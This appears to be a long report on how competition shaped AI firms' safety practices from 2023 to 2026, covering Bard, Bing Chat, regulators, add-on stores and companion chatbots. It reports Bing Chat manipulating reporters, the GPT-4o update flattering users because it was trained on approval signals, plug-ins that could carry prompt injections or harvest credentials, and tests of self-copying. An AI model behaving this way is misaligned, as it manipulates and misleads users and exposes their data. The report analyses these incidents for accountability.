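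When Google was making these plans, its own analysis found that its tools for detecting hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content did worse than OpenAI's reported results in every category. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the report by tweeting that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase" and that the change was disappointing. He said OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

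Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the company's product review council to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group, told her staff that his message was "This is the company priority," according to a recording reviewed by the New York Times. Some executives at the meeting said they would maintain safety standards.

Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories. At a meeting in December, Gennai said they still had to reach 100% on child safety. But on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that they did not need 99% and that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch. Bloomberg reported her remarks in April 2023, in an article that Insurance Journal ran as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

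The documents are much better evidence of a falling safety baseline than the dates of two launches, because they connect the changes to a named rival and show which standards Google meant to relax and which to keep. But they record plans, and it is less clear how far Google carried them out. Lily Lin, a Google spokesperson, told reporters in January that the company was still testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe".

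Meta appeared to face similar pressure, but there is less evidence for it. One employee told the Washington Post that colleagues had shared internal memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that efficient reviews mattered but that "the priority is to make the right decisions".

### The reviewers who opposed Bard

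Google asked its employees to test Bard before the release, and many of them thought it was not ready. One found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another found that its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", in an internal group message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

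In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she overruled the evaluation. Gennai responded that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She had then sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided on "a limited experimental launch" with better safeguards and disclaimers.

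Both sides agree that reviewers thought Bard unsafe to release, that the document that reached senior leaders no longer carried the reviewers' recommendation, and that those leaders approved the launch. Gennai explained the omission by saying that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. In an undated outline of Google's review process, however, reviewers decide whether the company should pursue a project, unless it might affect several products, in which case a council of senior executives decides.

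Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought people would forgive the flaws of a product labeled an "experiment". If Gennai described the rules correctly, the label also took away the reviewers' say over the launch. The earlier rules may have been weaker than the outline suggests, though. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside the cloud business, although sensitive subjects such as children and biometrics required one.

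Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers, and the New York Times to 15 people from Google and Microsoft. People with grievances are more likely to talk to reporters, and some of those who spoke had left Google after disputes about AI ethics. But a few people inside the company thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots, saw "some positive changes" in the code red.

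At the Dreamforce technology conference in October 2025, Pichai said that Google's chatbot still had technical problems in late 2022 and that Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI. He added that in a different world, Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", as reported in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

He may have meant a few months after ChatGPT, which is when Bard came out, or a few months after Bard. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had fired after he argued publicly that LaMDA was sentient, told the Washington Post that the company had planned to release LaMDA in full at the end of 2022. If either of them is roughly right, ChatGPT brought Google's launch forward by months at most. It may have changed Google's reviews more than its timetable.

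### What happened at Microsoft

The best-known document from Microsoft is an email from Sam Schillace, a technology executive. He wrote that worrying about things that could be fixed later was an "absolutely fatal error in this moment". He also argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". His reasoning fits the idea that a hit product gives rivals more to lose by waiting. But Schillace sent the email in March 2023, after Bing Chat was out, so it cannot explain the decision to launch.

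Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. It laid off the remaining members in mid-March 2023, in the middle of the rush to release chatbots. ChatGPT could have hastened the team's break-up, which was already under way when it launched.

Five current and former employees told the New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its responsible AI guidelines. Three people said ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used to build its systems. Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's responsible AI work, replied that key people did have access to the training data and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. She also said Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results.

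### Limits on conversations with Bing

Problems with Bing Chat appeared within days. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Such exchanges tended to come late in long conversations. A chatbot generates each reply by continuing the conversation so far, so hostile or emotional passages affect later replies, and more of them accumulate as a session goes on.

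On 17 February 2023, ten days after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. It said very long sessions could confuse the model. A new conversation starts with no history, so the limit dealt with the problem without changing the model. The limit also cut off users who had good reasons for a long conversation.

Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day. By early June they stood at 30 and 300. Within four months, Microsoft had released the chatbot without limits, imposed strict ones and gradually relaxed them. It was also adjusting the chatbot during those months, so the later increases did not necessarily mean it had stopped caring about safety. But outsiders had little way to check whether a conversation of 30 exchanges in June was as safe as one of five in February.

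The incident may have made Google more careful. When Google released Bard in March, its listed safeguards included a cap on the number of exchanges. An Associated Press review carried by Fortune (2023) found that Bard showed none of its rival's disturbing behaviour in its first weeks. It is plausible that Google adopted the cap because Microsoft had introduced one after the scandal, but Google did not say that it had learned from Bing, so the evidence is again a matter of timing.

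In February, an advertisement for Google's Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still released Bard six weeks later. Its leaders apparently thought that waiting would cost the company more than another embarrassment, because it had a search business worth $149 billion a year to protect.

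Bard was tamer in conversation but still unreliable. In April the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that Bard had written text promoting 78 of 100 false narratives, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, without correcting them. Google told Fortune that Bard was at an early stage and could sometimes give "inaccurate or inappropriate" results, and that the company would act against hateful or dangerous content.

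### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Journalists and users prompted the changes to Bing. In Italy the pressure came from a regulatory warning, which here means any public notice, order, demand for information or investigation by an authority, short of a final ruling. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, announced that OpenAI must temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It had taken similar action against the companion chatbot Replika in early February.

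The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no clear legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models. It also pointed out that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but OpenAI did not check their ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, and in April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order.

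OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after the announcement. By then it had published more information about how it used data and given Europeans a form to object to having their data used in training. Users in Italy had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. That same week OpenAI introduced a worldwide setting that let people keep their conversations out of training.

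These changes show that one authority could quickly make a company more cautious, even in the middle of a race. A firm that loses access to a whole country suffers immediately for its failures, which Askell and colleagues see as what keeps older industries careful. The privacy setting suggests that the effects can reach beyond the country that acts, although OpenAI might have introduced it anyway. The age check was weaker, because a child could get past it by giving a false answer, and the Garante asked OpenAI to keep working on age verification.

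In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run an information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The four-week interruption in 2023 affected the safety baseline more than the fine did.

### My AI and the British regulator

Snap put My AI inside an app that was popular with teenagers. In March 2023, a Washington Post columnist posed as a 15-year-old and got advice from it on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis. Researchers who posed as a 13-year-old girl received advice on a first sexual encounter with a 31-year-old man. In early April, Snap announced that My AI would take into account the birth date on a user's account, even if the user did not mention their age. Two weeks later, Snap opened the chatbot to everybody.

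Snap added a safeguard and widened access in the same month. The safeguard relied on the birth date users entered at sign-up, so it did nothing for children who had lied about their age. Unlike Google, which limited Bard to adults, Snap offered its chatbot to people as young as 13.

In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. It provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17, before launching it. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI in Britain until it had adequately assessed the risks.

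The ICO issued no such notice. Snap reviewed the risks more thoroughly and showed that it had taken measures against them, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a penalty. It warned other companies to assess the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market. The case improved Snap's paperwork and perhaps its safeguards, but the more thorough review came after millions of teenagers had the chatbot. Snap kept My AI running throughout the investigation, whereas OpenAI lost its Italian users until it made changes.

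### AI Overviews in 2024

Google took longer to put generated answers at the top of its main search page. It tested them with volunteers for about a year, then began showing them to all users in the United States in May 2024 as AI Overviews. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd results, including advice to add glue to pizza sauce, which came from an old Reddit joke, and to eat a small rock every day, which came from a satirical website.

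On 30 May Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. Google would detect nonsensical questions better, use less satire and forum material, and show the feature for fewer kinds of questions. It also tightened its rules for health topics. Reid said that some of the screenshots were fake, and that testing could not match millions of people asking it new questions.

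This rollback did not last either. Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries in August and to more than 100 in October, although it kept at least some of the new filters. The episode shows that more time before launch does not always prevent failures. Google's January 2023 plans had made accuracy a priority for AI in search, and the company tested AI Overviews for far longer than Bard. Long tests with volunteers can still miss failures that appear once a product has a much larger audience that is more inclined to provoke errors.

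### How OpenAI tried to avoid a race over GPT-4

While its competitors were responding to ChatGPT, OpenAI was preparing a more capable model, GPT-4, and worried about how the release would affect other companies. The GPT-4 system card, published on 14 March 2023, has a section on "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement before the launch.

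OpenAI also hired forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, to predict how the timing and publicity of GPT-4's release, and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect the race. They expected that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4's international effect would most likely come from higher demand for competing products in other countries.

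OpenAI was unusual in asking in advance how its product would affect other companies' safety practices, but it published no figures for the size of the predicted effects and called its approach experimental. It also seems not to have followed the main advice. It launched in March 2023, about seven months after it began preparing the release in early August 2022, which was too soon to fit six months of preparation and a further six of delay.

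OpenAI acknowledged learning from recent releases that a low-key announcement does little to prevent a race if the product offers new abilities that anyone can use. It did not name ChatGPT in that passage, but the description fits, because OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and it became popular anyway.

A firm that wants to slow a race has to restrain its partners as well as itself, and Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, weakened the plan further. On the day of GPT-4's release, Microsoft revealed that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of the model since launching 35 days earlier. People outside OpenAI were therefore already using GPT-4 in a product that competed directly with Google while OpenAI was still preparing its official release.

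The extra preparation improved the model by OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. The system card also described far more testing than OpenAI had published for ChatGPT. One outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, but it did not get to test the final version. OpenAI was therefore more cautious in several respects with GPT-4 than with ChatGPT, even as ChatGPT's launch was pushing Google to be less cautious.

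### Whether Anthropic's restraint changed anything

Anthropic had tried to avoid a race more directly, by holding Claude back until a similar product was public. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from CSET, treats this decision as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that will make the sender lose something if it fails to keep its word. An insincere sender would be reluctant to accept that loss, so others have some reason to believe the message.

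The study distinguishes signals by when and how the cost arises. A public commitment "ties the hands" of a company, which loses face if it breaks its promise. Sunk costs, such as a large investment in testing facilities, are paid at the start. Installment costs arise later and continue, while reducible costs come early but can be recovered over time. The study classes Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company gave up future revenue. It argues that the delay showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke, and that it helped promote responsible norms in the industry.

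By the same reasoning, "Decoding Intentions" finds GPT-4's system card less successful as a signal. Researchers welcomed the card, but excitement over ChatGPT had already overshadowed its message. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board at the time, which makes the criticism of OpenAI more striking but does not strengthen the argument about Anthropic.

Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying Claude, but there are good reasons to doubt that the delay worked as a signal. Anthropic did not publicly explain it until March 2023, when the race had already begun. Before then, outsiders could hardly have known whether the company was holding back a finished chatbot or still building one. Anthropic had also made no public promise to withhold Claude, so it could have released it without the embarrassment of going back on its word.

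Anthropic's chatbot may have influenced a competitor even though Anthropic held it back. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If that is right, the unreleased chatbot helped start the race that Anthropic wanted to avoid. Rivals who hear only rumours can learn that a product exists without learning that its owner intends to wait, which an announcement could make clear.

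The delay may still have gained some time. If Anthropic had released Claude in spring or summer 2022, and it had become as popular as ChatGPT later did, Google's code red might have come up to half a year earlier. Nobody can know whether Claude would have been such a hit, and there is little sign that Google or Microsoft used those months to build better safeguards.

Anthropic was also willing to hold Claude back only while no comparable chatbot was available, so the release of ChatGPT removed its reason for waiting. Much like a competitor clause, an unwritten rule of this kind can stop a firm from starting a race but does not slow the race once another firm has started it.

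Firms were again holding back models by 2026. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article that described leading companies as increasingly restricting access to their most capable systems, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The companies' stated concern was misuse for cyberattacks or dangerous biological research. Anthropic had given a different reason for withholding the first Claude, so the later restrictions are little evidence that the earlier delay had created a norm.

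## Stores for chatbots and add-ons, 2023 to 2025

On 23 March 2023, nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced plug-ins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services so that it could search for flights or order groceries. A store for such add-ons raises a separate safety question because the company running it did not build most of the products. Making the chatbot safe does little to stop a developer from using it to collect passwords. A store's safety baseline therefore depends on what the company checks before listing a product, what data and actions the product can access, and how readily the company removes it.

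### Plug-ins in 2023

To build a plug-in, a developer wrote a description of the service and a list of the requests it accepted. ChatGPT's model read both. If a user asked for a flight to Rome, the model could choose the plug-in of the travel site KAYAK, send the route and dates to KAYAK's server, and paraphrase the reply. The description and the reply both came from an outsider, and either could contain a prompt injection.

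OpenAI's red-teamers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could carry out such attacks, send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received, as the company reported in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). OpenAI gave these findings as one reason for releasing plug-ins in stages, starting with 12 partner companies and a waiting list. It also limited its own web-browsing plug-in to reading pages, so it could not submit forms.

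OpenAI staff reviewed new plug-ins largely by hand and in batches, according to the company's 2023 review page, which a user of the Chinese site CSDN reposted. Developers had to add a confirmation step to any request that might change a user's data, and OpenAI said it would remove plug-ins that changed after approval. It gave developers only temporary identifiers for users, which made tracking harder. But ChatGPT could give plug-ins information that the user had not typed, such as their country and state.

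Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, tested how well this worked. They compared the descriptions and specifications of the 268 plug-ins in the store on 6 June 2023 with a list of possible attacks, then installed and tried the suspicious ones. They found 35 plug-ins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account on another service, and six that could take control of a ChatGPT session.

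One plug-in, ChatSSHPlug, asked users for their server passwords or private keys. Another turned conversations into PDF files and received whatever was in them, including login details. The store also listed two identical copies of the plug-in Upskillr, hosted by different developers, so a user could easily have sent data to the wrong one.

These counts measure what plug-ins could do, and the researchers did not claim that the developers meant harm. A tool that manages servers needs some access to them. Still, OpenAI had approved plug-ins that asked for passwords, even though its human reviewers had fairly few products to check. When the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI thanked them but said the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That was a narrow standard, since most of the risk fell on users. At least one developer told the researchers that it had also reported a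 problem to OpenAI, which could have fixed it but had not.

OpenAI closed the plug-in store within a year of the first announcement. Users could not start new conversations with plug-ins after 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April, according to the forum post *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. The store had grown to just over 1,000 plug-ins, but there were early signs of weak demand. In June 2023, Willison wrote in *ChatGPT plugins don't have PMF* (product-market fit, or enough demand for a product) that he used OpenAI's own browsing and coding tools daily but had not found an outside plug-in that he kept using. OpenAI attributed the closure to the popularity of its newer custom chatbots. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes the company as saying that these now had all the features of plug-ins. Weak demand and a replacement product explain the closure better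 than safety does. The technology also survived, because developers could build much the same connections into the new chatbots.

### The GPT Store in 2024

In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can customize with their own instructions, reference files and tools without programming. Users had created more than three million by the time the GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024. Builders had to verify their name or website to list a GPT in the store. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the GPT Store* that it had set up a new review system with human and automated checks, and that users could report GPTs.

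OpenAI also planned to pay American builders based on how much people used their GPTs. *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom ChatGPT Apps* (2024) compared this with the payments that Quora, a smaller competitor known for its question-and-answer site, had already introduced for creators on its chatbot platform, Poe.

The review let through products that plainly broke the rules. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, which summarises a TechCrunch survey, describes numerous apparent violations and a deliberately low bar for entry. The survey doesn't show how common violations were, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) gives a rough idea. It examined 1,000 GPTs and found eight that offered prohibited services, such as gambling advice, and two whose builders may have manipulated the store's rankings. Eight in 1,000 is a low rate, but by March 2024 the store held hundreds of thousands of GPTs,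 so the same rate would mean that more than a thousand offered prohibited services.

Most GPTs could do less damage than a plug-in because they sent nothing to their builders' servers. The exceptions used Actions, OpenAI's successor to plug-ins, which pass data to an outside service. The largest of the audits, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024), covered 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 different Actions built into them, all collected in May 2024. Each Action came with a written description of the data it requested, so the researchers could use a language model to sort these requests into 145 types without running the Actions. Human reviewers checked a sample and found the sorting about 92% accurate.

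Only 4.6% of the GPTs had Actions. Of those, 9.1%, or roughly 500 GPTs (0.4% of the whole collection), had at least one that collected passwords, access keys or other credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. Incomplete disclosure was much more common. Only 5.8% of Actions had privacy policies that clearly disclosed all the data they collected, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), which summarises this audit and another by Carrillo and colleagues, adds that in over 37% of GPTs the data sent could not be reliably traced to a disclosure.

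Many builders also added Actions made by someone else. One GPT that suggested healthy recipes sent its recipe service only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. But it sent the user's entire question, including health details, to an advertising service that its builder had also added. OpenAI had recently lifted its restrictions on advertising in GPTs, so this part of the baseline became looser during 2024.

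The audit is weaker evidence about how OpenAI vetted GPTs than about what builders did. Wu and colleagues found nearly all the GPTs through unofficial lists and copied only 151 from the official store, so the collection probably includes many that OpenAI never featured or closely reviewed. Users could still open these in ChatGPT, and those who followed a link had no obvious way to tell them from GPTs that OpenAI had featured or closely reviewed.

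### Microsoft and Google held back

Microsoft responded to OpenAI's GPTs with a similar tool, Copilot GPT Builder. It announced the tool in January 2024 for subscribers to Copilot Pro, the paid version of its assistant, and launched it in mid-March, about four months after OpenAI introduced GPTs. Microsoft's users could make a chatbot for themselves or share it. Coverager's *Microsoft to retire GPT Builder feature* identifies publishing as the difference between the two products, because OpenAI's users could also offer their GPTs to the public.

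Less than four months later, Microsoft withdrew the feature from consumers. It stopped them from creating GPTs on 10 July 2024 and had deleted all existing ones, including its own, by 14 July. In *End of support for Copilot GPTs in Copilot Pro*, the company said it was concentrating on the core consumer product and moving its work on GPTs to business customers. It did not mention any incident or risk. Office Watch's *Major benefit removed from Copilot Pro* argued that the real reason was cost. That is an opinion, but it fits the timing and the decision to keep serving businesses better than a safety explanation does. Although the rollback was complete for consumers, it provides almost no evidence about how cautious Microsoft was.

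Google was slower. It released its custom chatbots, called Gems, to paying subscribers in August 2024 and did not open a public store for them.

Both companies therefore copied the custom chatbot and avoided the open marketplace. This kept them from having to police strangers' products on OpenAI's scale, but their reason may simply have been doubt that a marketplace was worth running. OpenAI's experience supports that doubt. People made millions of GPTs, yet 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with Codex-powered ‘workspace agents’ for teams* observed in April 2026 that GPTs had never become a key feature of ChatGPT. The GPT Store was a hit with builders, but probably not with enough users to put much pressure on OpenAI's rivals.

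OpenAI is now retiring GPTs as well. According to *GPTs in ChatGPT*, owners of personal accounts can no longer create them, and the standard retirement date for business customers is 11 December 2026. OpenAI is moving builders to a newer kind of add-on and again has not given safety as the reason.

### Apps inside ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced apps, a newer kind of add-on. An app can show its own buttons and maps inside a conversation and act for the user, for example by ordering groceries. On 17 December OpenAI opened a directory and invited all developers to submit apps. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs* reported that OpenAI would review each app before listing it.

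OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) set out the main conditions. Apps had to suit all audiences, have a clear privacy policy and request only the information they needed. When a user connected an app, ChatGPT would show what types of data it might share with the developer. The user could disconnect the app at any time, immediately ending its access.

| | Plug-ins, 2023 | GPTs, 2024 | Apps, from December 2025 |
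|---|---|---|---|
| Who could offer one | Developers invited from a waiting list | Paying users with a verified name or website | Any developer who passed review |
| Review before listing | Largely manual, in batches | Human and automated, with a low bar | Every app, against detailed guidelines |
| Size of the store | Just over 1,000 | Hundreds of thousands | 856 from outside developers in 2026 |
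| Data sent to outsiders | Parts of the conversation, sometimes location | Parts of the conversation, if the GPT had Actions | Data the app needs, with types shown to the user |
| Withdrawal | March to April 2024 | Under way in late 2026 | None; renamed plug-ins |

The figure for apps comes from *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), which also counted 32 connectors made by OpenAI. After the much larger GPT Store, OpenAI had returned to a catalogue about the size of its first one, small enough for people to check.

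By November 2026 OpenAI had gone back to calling these products plug-ins, and its rules covered many of the problems that Iqbal and colleagues had found three years earlier. The current *Plugin guidelines* ban copycat products, requests for the full conversation history, and descriptions that steer the model away from competing plug-ins. Developers may not show advertisements or collect passwords, health records or government identity numbers. They must label each function to show whether it can change anything or only read information, and whether a change could be destructive. ChatGPT uses these labels when it applies safeguards.

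OpenAI may have learned from the audits, but it has not credited them, and other app stores had similar rules long before. Stricter rules also don't guarantee better behaviour. OpenAI already prohibited collecting passwords and other credentials in 2024, when Wu and colleagues found hundreds of GPTs with Actions that collected credentials, mostly access keys rather than passwords. Requiring developers to verify their identity is probably more effective, because OpenAI can enforce this before listing anything and rejects submissions under unverified names. It is harder to control what happens to the data afterwards, and OpenAI still warns people who use GPTs with outside services that it does not audit how those services use or store their data.

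Review before listing is also limited because an add-on runs on its developer's server, so the developer can change it after approval. In 2023 OpenAI threatened to remove any plug-in that changed. Its current policy, described in *Upload and submit your plugin*, lets eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. Developers can therefore fix faults quickly, but users may be running a version that no person has reviewed.

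Some catalogues outside OpenAI's control have weaker protection. Many AI systems, including ChatGPT, now connect to add-ons through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry kept no version history of the tools each server offered, so a developer could change a tool's description without leaving a trace there. Popular servers were not reliably more secure than obscure ones, so users can't safely treat popularity as a substitute for review.

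OpenAI loosened its vetting with the GPT Store and tightened it again with apps, largely because the products were different. It could hardly have reviewed three million GPTs by hand, and most of them were only sets of instructions for a model it already controlled. There is little sign that a competitor's looser store led OpenAI to lower its standards in 2024, or that a competitor's stricter one led it to raise them in 2025.

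The 2025 rules also had to cover more dangerous products. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools that developers published for MCP between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something outside the chatbot, rather than only retrieve information, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Bad add-ons can now delete users' files or spend their money more often than in 2023, when they could mostly collect information about users. Stores therefore need stricter review to keep users as safe as before.

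## Companion chatbots and the protection of minors, 2023 to 2026

A companion chatbot is designed for friendship, romance or role-play. Users write many of the characters themselves, as they did with the GPTs in OpenAI's store, but they come back for the relationship rather than to finish a task. This makes some precautions more harmful to business. A company that makes its companions less affectionate, or turns teenagers away, loses some of the use it depends on, while a store loses little business by stopping a travel add-on from collecting passwords.

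The parts of the safety baseline that matter most here are the age limit, how a company checks ages, its rules on romantic and sexual conversation, and what the chatbot does when a user mentions suicide.

### From Replika to Ani

Luka, a start-up in San Francisco, released Replika in 2017. Each user created and named one companion to talk to, and subscribers could make it a romantic partner. In early 2023 Reuters reported that Replika had about two million users, of whom 250,000 paid.

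Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, who had worked on chatbots at Google, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened its product to the public on 16 September 2022, 75 days before ChatGPT. Users talk to characters modelled on celebrities and fictional figures, or make their own, and the replies often describe gestures and facial expressions. The company reached a valuation of $1 billion in little more than a year, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. Character.AI later had more than 20 million monthly users.

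Larger firms followed slowly. Meta introduced 28 AI characters on 27 September 2023, some with the faces of celebrities such as Snoop Dogg. It dropped the celebrities the next summer and let users build characters instead. Google rehired Character.AI's founders in August 2024 and licensed the company's technology. On 14 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added companions to its Grok app. The best known was Ani, an animated woman who kept a score of her affection for the user and became sexually explicit once the score was high enough. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica in ChatGPT for adults, a plan that became known as adult mode.

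| Product | Public release | Age limit or rating | How the company checked age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 2017 | 17+ in app stores; 13 under its own terms, with a parent's permission | It did not, as of early 2023 |
| Character.AI | 16 September 2022 | 13, or 16 in the European Union | Users entered a birth date |
| Meta's characters | 27 September 2023 | Open to teenagers by 2025 | Birth date on the account |
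| Ani | 14 July 2025 | 12+ for the Grok app in Apple's store | No proof of age |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | None; announced 14 October 2025 | 18 | Age prediction, with proof of age in doubtful cases |

Meta launched its characters 376 days after Character.AI's release, and xAI launched Ani 1,032 days after it. The chatbots that followed ChatGPT took between 69 and 111 days. The longer lags are poor evidence that Meta and xAI hurried to respond to Character.AI, and by 2025 xAI was competing with ChatGPT at least as much as with Character.AI. Better evidence that competition affected safety practices comes from inside Meta and OpenAI.

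### Meta's rules for its characters

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal published *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children*. Its reporters had posed as teenagers and found that Meta's chatbots, some using celebrities' voices, would take part in sexual role-play. The article also reported that testers at a 2023 hacking conference had found Meta's chatbot less likely to misbehave than its rivals, but dull. According to people familiar with the episode, managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought the team was being too cautious, and Meta exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Employees recalled Zuckerberg saying, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this."

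If those recollections are accurate, Meta loosened a rule because Zuckerberg feared losing a market. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards and called the newspaper's tests manufactured, but it stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main assistant for sexual role-play.

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that an internal Meta guide permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (*Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*). The guide, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. It also allowed chatbots to describe a child's attractiveness, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the guide, as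 had its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. The guide noted that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal. It therefore shows the limit of what Meta tolerated, but not how often the chatbots reached it. Still, the approvals make it difficult to dismiss the passages as one person's mistake.

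The guide includes no explanation of why Meta set the limit there. The evidence for a link to competition comes from employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. It is weaker than the evidence from Google's code red slides, in which Google named both the changes and the rival.

### OpenAI's flattering update and its plan for adult mode

Many people used ChatGPT as a companion, though OpenAI did not sell it as one. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised users' bad ideas, encouraged their anger and agreed with their doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

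To train a chatbot, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new signal had probably weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

The update did well in automated tests, and people in a small trial preferred it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the favourable results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even without a measurement to support them.

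OpenAI's account does not mention a competitor. It shows how a company can unintentionally make a product more like a flattering companion by training it on what users approve of in the moment. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, and its new rule made its review stricter. In August 2025 it went further and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less, but so many users complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

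The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more direct evidence of competition. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people with access to the message. He said the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

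On 14 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. Two months earlier, when an interviewer asked him for a decision that was good for the world but did not help OpenAI win, he had said that the company had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT, which many listeners took as a reference to Ani. To explain the October change, Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, now had better tools for that problem, and wanted to treat adults like adults. Given Turley's message, growth probably also mattered, but the message did not mention erotica, and nothing public shows that his goal led to the plan.

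### Italy's order against Replika

The first regulatory warning about companion chatbots came before most of the large firms had entered the market. In early February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were minors. It also cited the risk to emotionally fragile people and the possibility that children could receive sexual replies. The Garante acted against ChatGPT two months later.

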